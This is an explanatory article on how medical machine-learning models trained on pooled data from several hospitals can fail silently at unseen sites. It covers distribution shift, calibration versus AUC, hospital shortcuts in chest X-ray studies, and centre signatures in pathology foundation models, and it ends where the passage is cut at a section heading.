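# Silent failure when models trained on pooled sites reach a new site

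## What silent failure at a new site means

Medical machine-learning models use an image or a patient's record to estimate how likely the patient is to have or develop a condition. Developers train these models on past cases with known answers. One hospital may have too few cases, or too little variety among them, so developers often train a single model on combined data from several hospitals, which is called pooled training. Each source of data is called a site, and has its own equipment, patients and labelling habits. The hospitals that later use the model often contributed no data to it. At such an unseen site, the model can fail silently, meaning that it makes many more mistakes than its published results suggest and nobody there notices.

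In an invented but ordinary case, a model trained at three hospitals searches chest X-rays for pneumonia. In 1,000 new X-rays from those hospitals, 100 patients have pneumonia. The model flags 85 of them, along with 90 of the 900 patients without it. A fourth hospital then installs the model, and 100 of its first 1,000 X-rays also show pneumonia. The model flags only 60 of those, along with 115 of the other 900. It still returns a probability for each image at the usual speed, and because it flags 175 of every 1,000 X-rays in both places, a radiologist glancing down the list would see about the expected amount of pneumonia. But missed pneumonias have risen from 15 to 40, and total mistakes from 105 to 155. In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) write that such systems fail this way in any industry, by making wrong decisions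 without crashing or leaving an entry in an error log.

### Why a random split does not test for it

The usual check on a model is a random split. Developers shuffle all their cases, set aside perhaps a fifth, train on the rest and count the mistakes on the part they set aside. This does catch a model that has merely memorised its training cases. With pooled data, though, the shuffle puts X-rays from all three hospitals on both sides of the split, so the test set is a fresh helping of the same mixture. If hospital 1 supplies a share w₁ of the cases and the model's error rate there is R₁, and so on for the others, the random test estimates

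R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₃R₃

The sum does not include the fourth hospital's error rate, R₄, so a larger test set makes the estimate of R more precise without reducing the uncertainty about R₄.

In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) say that the right test depends on what will be new when the model goes into use. If the hospital will be new, the developers have to hold out whole hospitals. Repeating a random split many times is no substitute, because it only gives a steadier estimate of the wrong quantity. They give the example of 600 EEG segments from 30 people, which count as only 30 independent units for any claim about new people. By the same reasoning, 50,000 X-rays from three hospitals count as three units for a claim about new hospitals. A leave-one-site-out test (train on all sites but one, test on that one, repeat for each) measures the right quantity,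 though with so few sites the estimate is very uncertain.

Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, give an extreme example of what a random split can miss. They took a widely used collection of children's chest X-rays, labelled normal or pneumonia, and trained a classifier only on file properties such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings, without any pixels. In cross-validation within the training images, with each of five parts serving in turn as the test set, its balanced accuracy was 0.992. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sick children and the share of healthy children classified correctly. On the separate test images that come with the collection, it was 0.496, no better than chance. Nobody knows why the two sets of images differ, because the released records don't explain in detail how the images were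 acquired and selected, so this is not evidence about a second hospital. But some accident of file handling linked the file properties to the diagnosis in the training images, and because cross-validation drew both its training and test parts from those images, the classifier could score well by using that link.

### What differs from one hospital to the next

Write x for the input, say an X-ray, and y for the correct answer. P(x) is then the distribution of images a hospital produces, P(y) is how common the condition is there, and P(y|x) is the probability of the condition given the image, which is the thing the model tries to estimate. Any difference between the training data and the data the model meets in use is a distribution shift. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sort these shifts by their cause. Four of them come up constantly when a model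 moves between hospitals:

- Acquisition shift comes from scanners, protocols or image processing. The same chest gives a different x, so P(x) changes, and P(y|x) may change with it. Example: the training hospitals used fixed X-ray units, and the new one images many patients in bed with a portable machine.
- Prevalence shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y), the way the disease looks, stays the same. Example: one patient in ten has sepsis at the old hospital and one in five at the new one.
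- A change in patient mix alters P(x) and leaves P(y|x) alone. Example: the developers trained the model on elderly patients, and the new hospital treats younger ones.
- A change in labelling standard alters P(y|x), because identical images receive different answers. Example: radiologists at one hospital record a faint shadow as pneumonia, and their colleagues elsewhere do not.

Prevalence shift does more damage than the notation suggests, because it changes P(y|x) even when the disease looks the same at every site. Suppose that at every hospital a certain shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. Where 100 patients in 1,000 have pneumonia, 80 sick and 90 healthy people show the shadow, so 47% of people with the shadow have pneumonia. Where 200 in 1,000 have it, 160 sick and 80 healthy people show the shadow, and the figure is 67%. Papers define prevalence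 shift inconsistently. Castro and colleagues define it with P(x|y) fixed, as do Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, but Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, write it with P(y|x) fixed, which describes a change in patient mix.

A change in patient mix should be harmless, since the relation between image and disease still holds. Castro and colleagues accept this in principle, provided the training data cover the kinds of patient the new hospital sees. A model trained without children, for example, comes with no guarantee about children. For a change in labelling standard, however, Castro and colleagues see no clear solution other than the tedious work of reconciling the labels or annotating some of the data again.

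Real hospitals seldom differ in only one of these respects. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, consider mixed shifts the norm. They open with a fictional sepsis model that stops working at a second hospital. The investigators notice that the input distribution differs, so they apply a standard correction for a changed P(x), giving more weight to the training patients who resemble the new ones. Performance barely improves. The second hospital's monitoring equipment gives different readings for the same patient, so the right remedy is to recalibrate the measurements.

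The same confounding appears in real data. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial product at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, on X-rays that weren't used to develop it. Pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, was present in 4.3% of the patients at one hospital and 32.9% at another. The X-ray machines came from four manufacturers, and each hospital's own radiologists set the reference answers. The share of consolidations (areas of lung filled with fluid or other material) that the system found ranged from 43% to 86% across the hospitals. One hospital had only 14 consolidations, and the spread could be chance (p = 0.25), so Basar and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. Even if the spread is real, the study can't separate the effects of prevalence, machines and readers,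 because all three varied together.

A hospital that supplied training data can also drift away from that data over time. Guan and colleagues treat this drift and the move to a new site as the same mathematical problem, comparing two samples. They differ in practice because a new site may be far from the training data on its first day and have no earlier period of good performance to compare against.

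### Sensitivity, specificity, AUC and calibration

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the model flags. For the invented pneumonia model, it was 85% (85 of 100) at the training hospitals and 60% at the fourth hospital. Specificity is the share of healthy patients the model does not flag. It was 90% (810 of 900) at the training hospitals and 87% (785 of 900) at the fourth. Both measures depend on the threshold, the probability at which the model flags a patient.

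AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it does not depend on a threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.6 and two healthy ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the sick patient has the higher score in three of the four sick-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk will have the condition.

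A model can keep one of these properties and lose another. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every probability by 100 would not change the AUC. The four scores would become 0.009, 0.006, 0.007 and 0.002, and the AUC would still be 0.75, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model would flag nobody.

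Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) observed something close to this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on X-rays from a single hospital, the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, so the experiment did not involve pooling. Then they tested both at Stanford and in Hanoi with the thresholds they had tuned on NIH data. At Stanford, one network's sensitivity for edema, fluid in the lungs, fell from 0.424 to 0.008, or one of the 121 X-rays that showed it. Its AUC for edema there was still 0.83. The network still ranked patients fairly well, but almost every patient with edema scored below the threshold, so anyone who read only the AUC would have missed the failure. The other network's sensitivity for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, rose from 0.495 to 0.700. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets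 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise reports that, across several public X-ray collections, F1, a score that depends on the threshold, fell much more sharply at external sites than AUC did.

When a model fails at a new site, the problem is often its calibration. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a methods guide, describes it as common for a model to still rank patients adequately in a new setting but give inaccurate probabilities. Its example is EuroSCORE, a 1999 model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, which consistently overestimated deaths in data from 2001 to 2011. Models can also underestimate risk. Guan and colleagues note that a model trained where 10% of patients have sepsis may underpredict the risk at a hospital where 20% do. For example, it might give 100 patients an average risk of 10% when 20 of them have sepsis.

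### One case or a whole site

Researchers use "silent failure" to mean two different things. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) use it for a single wrong prediction with a high confidence score. The score is meant to be low when the prediction is likely to be wrong, so a doctor who sees a high score has no cue to check the case again. Applied to a site, the term means that the error rate has risen without triggering an alarm.

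Silent mistakes on individual X-rays and silent failure at a whole site can each occur without the other. Suppose all 155 mistakes at the fourth hospital have probabilities close to the threshold, and the software marks those X-rays as uncertain. None of these mistakes is silent, and a radiologist rereads each image. But if nobody counts the mistakes, the hospital never learns that the model's error rate is nearly 50% higher than it was elsewhere, and the model has failed silently at that site. At one of the training hospitals, the model makes 105 mistakes per 1,000 X-rays, as its developers promised. If ten of those mistakes have a confidence of 97%, they are silent failures even though the site's overall error rate is as expected.

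Bungert and colleagues stress that even a perfectly calibrated classifier can fail silently on many individual cases. Of 1,000 predictions made with 95% confidence, such a classifier gets about 50 wrong, and those errors have the same confidence as the correct predictions.

New cases arrive without correct answers, so a model's performance across a whole site is hard or impossible to assess after deployment, as Castro and colleagues observe. The site can monitor the model's outputs, but these may hardly change. When Roschewitz and colleagues varied the mix of scanners in a set of mammograms, a statistical test on the model's outputs for 250 examinations detected only 25% of the changes.

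### Early history

The problem is much older than neural networks. In 1961 Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, using naive Bayes, a method that combines the frequency of each symptom in each disease as though the symptoms were independent. The model failed on outside data. Bruce and Yarnall followed it up with data from three sites, saw similar failures from one site to another, and attributed them to differences in the conditional probabilities, meaning that the same disease produced the same symptoms more often at some sites than at others. A decade later Alvan Feinstein argued that probabilistic diagnosis was fatally flawed because the accuracy of clinical observations, their definitions and the prevalence of disease all varied across sites. Ten years after that Tim de Dombal, who had large surveys showing that prevalence and presentation vary dramatically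 by location, doubted that anyone would ever design a diagnostic engine on one site's data that worked at others. An early result of his on pooling showed that, at each contributing hospital, probabilities pooled over all the sites did much better than probabilities borrowed from another site, but not quite as well as the hospital's own.

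## How pooled data teaches a model to recognise the hospital

X-rays contain many more clues to the hospital that recorded them than the tables of symptoms that de Dombal pooled. Machines, exposure settings, image processing and the lettering in the corner vary between hospitals, so a neural network trained on pooled X-rays can learn to recognise where an image came from. If the disease is more common at one hospital than at another, recognising the hospital also helps the network predict the diagnosis. The hospital is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere.

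*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes two imaginary hospitals. One mostly does preventive examinations, so nearly all its microscope slides show healthy tissue. The other specialises in breast cancer. A model trained on slides from both can separate healthy from cancerous tissue by recognising which laboratory's equipment produced each slide, and testing on a random split of the pooled slides would probably not reveal this. Real sites can differ almost as much. *Robust Learning via Conditional Prevalence Adjustment* (2023) reports that in a public archive of skin images, the share showing melanoma ranges from 0% to 40% across ten contributing collections.

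### Why training rewards the shortcut

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient has pneumonia depend on the image and on the hospital:

odds of pneumonia = likelihood ratio of the finding × odds of pneumonia at that hospital

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a finding appears in sick patients than in healthy ones. For the shadow in the earlier example it is 8, because the shadow appears in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. At a hospital where 34.2% of X-rays show pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has an 81% chance of having pneumonia. At a second hospital, where 1.2% of X-rays show it, the chance is 9%. A patient without the shadow at the first hospital still has a 10% chance, which is slightly higher than the chance for a patient with the shadow at the second.

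Training adjusts the network to bring its predicted probabilities closer to the recorded labels across the whole pool. A network that ignores the hospital has to give every shadowed image the same probability, which will be too low for one hospital and too high for the other. A network that picks up the hospital from the image can give 81% at the first and 9% at the second, which fits the labels better, so training favours it. These probabilities are also correct for new patients at those two hospitals. At a third hospital, the network still adjusts its probabilities, but according to which of the two hospitals' images the new ones resemble. If the third hospital's machines produce images like those of the first, the network applies the first hospital's high starting odds to the third hospital's patients, however rare pneumonia is among them.

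### The AUC of a model that uses only the hospital

How much can the shortcut add to a test score? Suppose a model ignores the patient entirely and gives every image from the high-prevalence hospital one score and every image from the other hospital a lower one. Let p be the share of all positives that come from the high-prevalence hospital, and q the share of all negatives that do. Draw one sick and one healthy patient at random:

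- With probability p(1 − q), the sick patient comes from the high-prevalence hospital and the healthy one from the other. The model ranks them correctly, which counts as 1.
- With probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), both come from the same hospital. The scores tie, which counts as ½.
- With probability (1 − p)q, the hospitals are the other way round. The model ranks the pair wrongly, which counts as 0.

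Adding these up gives

AUC = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = (1 + p − q)/2

When prevalence is equal, p equals q and the AUC is 0.5.

The prevalences of 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% at the NIH Clinical Center come from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The test sets held 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 22,062 NIH images, so there should be about 2,869 positives from Mount Sinai and 265 from NIH, which makes p 0.915. The negatives number about 5,519 and 21,797, which makes q 0.202. The formula then gives an AUC of 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 when they ranked the test images by hospital prevalence alone. The small difference probably arises because 34.2% is the prevalence in the whole Mount Sinai collection. The accuracy figures for its test images imply a prevalence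 nearer 35.7%, and with that the formula gives 0.86.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The study by Zech and colleagues covers 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They trained the same type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, and used Indiana only for testing. The AUCs for pneumonia were:

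| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Pooling hardly changed the AUC within either training hospital. It went from 0.802 to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and from 0.750 to 0.733 at NIH. But the pooled model scored 0.931 on the combined test set. In about 73% of the sick-healthy pairs in that set, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from NIH, so a model can rank them correctly by recognising the hospital. A model that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ranked patients within each hospital as well as the pooled model did, would have a combined AUC of 0.929.

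That agreement does not prove the network worked this way. Most Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and their disease may have been easier to see. But the images did contain information that identified the hospital system. A separate network trained to name the system was right for 22,050 of the 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of the 8,388 from Mount Sinai, over 99.9% in both cases, and for 95.6% of those from Indiana.

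Some clues were easy to find, such as the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left or right, which differed between hospitals. Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

A model can also learn to recognise departments within a single hospital system. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, without one error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), which used machines from a different manufacturer. The archive also stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only later, when they looked through the images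 by hand.

To test whether the difference in prevalence between hospitals inflated the score, Zech and colleagues built five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Overall pneumonia prevalence was 5% in every cohort, but the split of cases between the two hospitals varied. In the table below, the "hospital only" AUCs are calculated with the formula above, and the other AUCs are the study's measurements.

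| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital only | Internal test | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal prevalence, the internal score predicted the score at Indiana well. Imbalance in either direction raised the internal score, while the score at Indiana fell. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% interval is 0.552 to 0.730 for the score of 0.641, and 0.645 to 0.819 for the score of 0.732.

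The original pooled model had a higher AUC at Indiana (0.815) than the models trained at one hospital (0.725 and 0.756), although with 39 cases those intervals overlap too. But pooling raised the expected score more than the actual one. A developer who trained on NIH alone would have expected 0.750 and got 0.725 at Indiana, while one who trained on the pooled data would have expected 0.931 and got 0.815. When Zech and colleagues set the threshold separately on each test set to catch about 95% of pneumonias, the pooled model flagged 29% of healthy patients in the combined internal test and 77% at Indiana.

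The study cannot show why the hospitals differed so much in prevalence. Labelling may be part of the reason, since the program that read Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

Similar gaps have turned up since. The networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from new hospital systems instead of their own test images. A second set of networks, trained on X-rays from a single region, also did well on internal tests and badly on external ones, so drawing data from neighbouring hospitals does not guarantee that a model will work elsewhere.

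Wang, Woodward and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Knowledge Aggregation for Microbial Keratitis*, compared a site-only model with their own model, which uses photographs and clinical details to decide whether an eye infection is bacterial or fungal. In their data, 82% of patients from India had fungal infections and 82% of those from the United States had bacterial ones. Their model's AUC was 0.899 overall, but 0.839 within India and 0.670 within the United States. A rule that used only the country had an AUC of 0.782, exactly what the formula gives, and classified 81.9% of patients correctly, compared with 84.5% for the model. The model misclassified about 70% of the American fungal infections and 61% of the Indian bacterial ones.

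Wang and colleagues do not attribute all of the errors to a shortcut. Models trained separately in each country also struggled with the locally rarer organism, and there were only 87 American fungal cases, so scarcity and difficulty must account for some of the errors. But the pattern remained when the researchers removed the country from the clinical details or used the photographs alone.

### When a second hospital makes a model worse

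In Zech and colleagues' study, pooling appeared to help at the unseen site. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often pooling hurts the patients a model serves worst. The researchers took four public chest X-ray collections, treated each as a hospital, and trained models for nine labels on images from one hospital or two. They then divided the test images from the two hospitals into four groups (sick and healthy patients at each) and recorded the lowest of the four accuracies. Adding the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings (43%). Part of the benefit in the other settings came from having more images. When the training set was held to its original size, pooling lowered worst-group accuracy in 51% of settings.

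These tests favoured pooling because the added hospital was one of the two used for testing. Adding it would help less at a truly unseen hospital. However, worst-group accuracy depends on the threshold and was very low throughout, with a median of 0.16 for pneumonia. Some of the drops in accuracy may therefore reflect badly placed thresholds rather than a poorer ability to rank patients.

There is good evidence that the shortcut was involved. A model that uses the hospital to predict disease should improve on sick patients at the high-prevalence hospital and healthy patients at the low-prevalence one, and get worse on everyone else. This pattern appeared in 37 of the 47 harmful cases. Information about an X-ray's source was also hard to avoid. An 8-by-8-pixel square from the centre of the image was enough to distinguish two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy.

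Adding another hospital's data almost always improved detection of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but often worsened detection of pneumonia, even though the prevalence of both conditions differed between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the network relies less on recognising the hospital. For most diseases, the harm was greatest when the disease was much less common at the added hospital than at the original one.

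The shortcut is strongest when an outside source supplies only sick patients. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, started from a Canadian screening programme with 5,997 examinations, of which 149 were suspicious. To give the model more examples, they added abnormal cases from two public collections, while every normal image came from the programme. With no negatives from outside, q is 0 and the formula becomes (1 + p)/2. If nine in ten positives were imported, where p is 0.9, source alone would give an AUC of 0.95 on the pooled data.

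On the programme's own test images, where knowing the source doesn't help the model, AUC fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with one collection added, 0.640 with the other and 0.620 with both. At a fixed threshold, sensitivity fell from 66% to 53%. A classifier built on the same image features identified the source collection almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998), even though all the images had been preprocessed identically. The shortcut may not explain the whole loss, because the abnormalities in the added collections were more obvious than those found at screening, and one collection consisted of scanned film. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of a fixed network, and a fully trained network might behave differently.

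### The data addition dilemma

Developers who have used up their own hospital's records face a choice that Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, put at the centre of their study. More records reduce the random error in what the model learns, but records from elsewhere can pull the training data away from the patients it will serve. In a simplified version, let d₁ be the distance between a small, well-matched source and the target patients, and d₂ the distance for a large, poorly matched one. If the first source supplies n₁ of n training records and distances average in proportion, the pool's distance is

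d = (n₁/n)d₁ + (1 − n₁/n)d₂

If 1,000 well-matched records are at a distance of 0.1 from the target and 3,000 others are at 0.5, the pool's average distance is 0.4. Adding the 3,000 records quadruples both the amount of data and the distance. Real measures of distance do not average this simply, but Shen and colleagues prove that for a broad family of them, adding a sufficiently distant source moves the pool away from the target.

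They then tried it with twelve American intensive-care units, predicting which patients would die. Adding records from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. To choose which hospitals' records to combine, they trained a small classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart, reasoning that similar hospitals are hard to distinguish. At hospital 199, adding the three most similar hospitals raised a simple model's AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. The classifier's score is a rough guide. Across all pairs of hospitals, it had a correlation of only −0.30 with the change in AUC when a model was trained at one hospital and tested at the other. For one neural network, adding even the three least similar hospitals helped slightly at hospital 443.

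Later work gives the similarity approach mixed support. *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination* (2025) describes a way to compare hospitals before they share any records. When each hospital added data from the one partner this method recommended, results improved at all but two hospitals, and with two or three partners they improved at all of them. But Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, found that neither similarity nor the number or share of patients from a particular ethnic group in the added data predicted whether accuracy would improve for that group. At hospital 458, every possible addition raised overall accuracy but lowered it for patients recorded as "Other".

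The change in accuracy did track the gap between the share of patients a model predicts will die and the share who do. Some of that relationship is arithmetic, because a model that predicts death for 10% of patients when 6% die must be wrong about at least 4% of them. Tan and colleagues propose adding whichever data source closes the gap, but measuring the gap requires known outcomes from the target hospital, which a developer selling to an unseen site does not have.

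Without such outcomes, pooling can protect against choosing the worse source. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) trained networks to detect glaucoma in eye photographs from two public datasets, separately and pooled, and tested them on a third. The average AUC was 0.695 with pooling and 0.702 with a single dataset. The pooled AUC was 0.034 higher than that of the worse single source and 0.048 lower than that of the better one. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) reports that centralised training on several institutions' data brought only modest gains over training on a hospital's full local data. Multi-site training was most useful where local data were limited.

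### Balancing prevalence between hospitals

The obvious remedy is to remove the difference in prevalence, which Compton and colleagues did by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the prevalences matched. Balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 settings where adding a second hospital had done harm. In 33 of those 45, training on the balanced pair also beat training on one hospital. Leaving out the second hospital was still better in the other 12.

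Balancing helps most when the prevalences are far apart. It is less attractive when the pool already worked well, because it discards data. Of the 61 settings where adding a hospital had helped, balancing made the result worse in 26. Zech and colleagues found a similar pattern. The model trained on their balanced cohort had an internal score that was not inflated, but it scored only 0.732 at Indiana, while the model trained on the full, unbalanced pool, with many more images, scored 0.815.

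Developers can also keep every patient and show the network the rarer combinations more often. Wang and colleagues tried this with the eye infections. The share of American fungal infections the model recognised rose from 30% to 42%, though it still missed most of them. The share of Indian bacterial infections it recognised rose from 39% to 51%, but the share of American bacterial infections fell from 97% to 91%.

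The hospital can still affect predictions even when prevalence is perfectly matched and no data is lost. A hazy patch might come from pneumonia or from the way one hospital's machine renders a healthy lung. If the image does not show which hospital took it, the network has to weigh the two explanations by how common each was in training, and those proportions may be wrong elsewhere. Compton and colleagues draw on earlier theory for this point, and one of their results is consistent with it. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, the label for which the network's internal features identified the hospital least reliably (93% of the time, against 99%).

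Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* that a model's expected error stays the same however the link between hospital and diagnosis changes, provided the model's output is independent of the hospital given the diagnosis. This condition means that sick patients get the same spread of scores at every hospital, and so do healthy ones. Equal prevalence in the training data does not by itself produce this independence, which is one motivation for training methods that penalise site-dependent features. The theorem also assumes that overall prevalence stays fixed and that images from a given hospital, for a given diagnosis, look as they did in training. It therefore covers a new mixture of the pooled hospitals, but gives no guarantee for an unseen hospital whose scanners produce images unlike any in the pool.

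## Hospital signatures in large pretrained pathology models

Adding hospitals to the pool brings in more scanners, and with enough of them perhaps no new hospital would produce unfamiliar images. Pathology is a good place to test this because developers have trained large networks, called pathology foundation models, on slides from many laboratories. Prov-GigaPath, for example, was trained on 171,189 slides from 28 cancer centres, according to the survey *A new era in computational pathology*. A foundation model learns general features of tissue from slides without diagnoses, and other developers then use it to build diagnostic tools. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* states the usual expectation that models pretrained on many centres' slides should cope better with unfamiliar stains and scanners than networks pretrained on everyday photographs.

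### What a laboratory leaves on a slide

A slide holds a thin slice of tissue, usually dyed with haematoxylin and eosin, which colour the cell nuclei purple and most of the rest pink. Laboratories cut and stain the slices differently and scan them on different machines, so the same tumour can look redder, paler or sharper at one hospital than at another.

A scanned slide can exceed a billion pixels, so software divides it into small square patches. The foundation model converts each patch into an embedding, a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Patches in which the model detects similar features get similar embeddings. To detect stomach cancer, for example, a developer usually leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains a small classifier on the embeddings.

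Recognising the hospital helped Zech and colleagues' X-ray networks predict pneumonia. A foundation model sees no diagnoses during pretraining, yet it can pick up the same kind of signature. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that pretraining rewards features that capture recurring structure in the images. A laboratory's colours recur across its slides, so a model can learn them too. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that the models' embeddings still contained distinct hospital signatures, which could lead to misclassification.

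### The Robustness Index

How strong is the signature compared with the biology? de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a measure based on neighbours. For each patch, they found the 50 other patches with the most similar embeddings and counted how many showed the same class of tissue and how many came from the same medical centre. The Robustness Index is the ratio of the two counts, each summed over all patches:

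R = neighbours of the same class / neighbours from the same centre

Take an invented breast-cancer patch from hospital A, and look at only ten neighbours:

| | From hospital A | From other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 3 | 1 |
| Other cancers | 5 | 1 |

Four of the patch's neighbours share its cancer type and eight share its hospital, so R is 4/8, or 0.5. An R above 1 means that patches are closer to others of the same cancer type than to others from the same hospital.

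De Jong and colleagues used slides of five cancers (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach) from five centres in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. Not every centre had supplied every cancer, so 20 combinations of cancer and centre were available. They took ten slides from each combination and ten patches from each slide, for a total of 2,000 patches.

Of the ten foundation models tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1 for robustness, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, below the 0.84 of its predecessor, Phikon. A simple classifier (logistic regression) trained on Phikon-v2's embeddings correctly identified the centre for 99.3% of patches and the cancer type for 83%. With the shorter of two versions of Virchow2's embeddings, the figures were 95.7% and 78.6%, so even the most robust model's embeddings retained most of the information about the centre.

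Individual slides also have signatures, which can inflate such figures if patches from one slide end up in both the training and test data. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) identified which of nine prostate slides from a single institution a patch came from with 81% to 90% accuracy, depending on the model, compared with 11% for guessing.

### Twenty models and a new definition

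A larger benchmark followed in July 2025. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, tested 20 models on 28 tissue classes from 34 medical centres, and found robustness deficits in all of them. Their benchmark, PathoROB, keeps the name "robustness index" but changes the formula. It ignores neighbours that share both the class and the centre, or neither, because they can't show which of the two brought the patches together. With SO for same class, other centre, and OS for other class, same centre, the new index is

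RI = SO / (SO + OS)

For the invented patch, that is 1/(1 + 5), or 0.17. The new index runs from 0 to 1, whereas the old one has no upper limit. SO equals OS when the old index is 1 and the new one is 0.5, but the numbers aren't otherwise comparable. Virchow2 scored 1.2 on the old index. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.86 on the new one, although the model had not become less robust. The two studies also used different images and numbers of neighbours.

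Ebbert and Della Corte report that PathoROB scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and had a correlation of 0.692 with the amount of training data. According to the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, where some of the benchmark's developers work, the best performers were larger models with more diverse training data and models that combine images with text reports. Scale therefore seems to help, but a comparison of 20 models that differ in many ways doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from having more hospitals. Virchow2 gives reason to doubt that hospital count explains much of it. The model is among the more robust, yet one institution supplied 85% of its slides, as Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025) note in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*.

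A model's average score can also hide a great deal. Phikon-v2 averages 0.47, but Filiot and colleagues measured 0.77 on oesophageal tissue and 0.02 on Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node slides from Dutch hospitals. On Camelyon, the index itself has a weakness. Many patches have no informative neighbours, so they drop out of the calculation, and Grisi and colleagues found that only 10% to 46% of patches counted, depending on the model. They propose comparing distances instead. For each patch, let d_SO be the average distance to the five nearest patches of the same class from other centres, and d_OS the average distance to the five nearest patches of another class from the same centre. The margin is then

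(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

Each patch gets a margin, which is positive when biology dominates. The ranking of models on Camelyon hardly changed, but the margin also shows how many patches are at risk within each model. The share of Camelyon patches with a margin of zero or less ranged from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L.

Kömen and colleagues also tried to remove the signature without retraining the foundation models. They used stain normalisation, which recolours each image to match a reference, and batch correction, which adjusts the embeddings to remove systematic differences between centres. The corrections considerably reduced the risk of errors, but even together they did not eliminate the loss of performance across centres. In one of the benchmark's examples, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital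 that the classifier had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

### Encoding the hospital and relying on it

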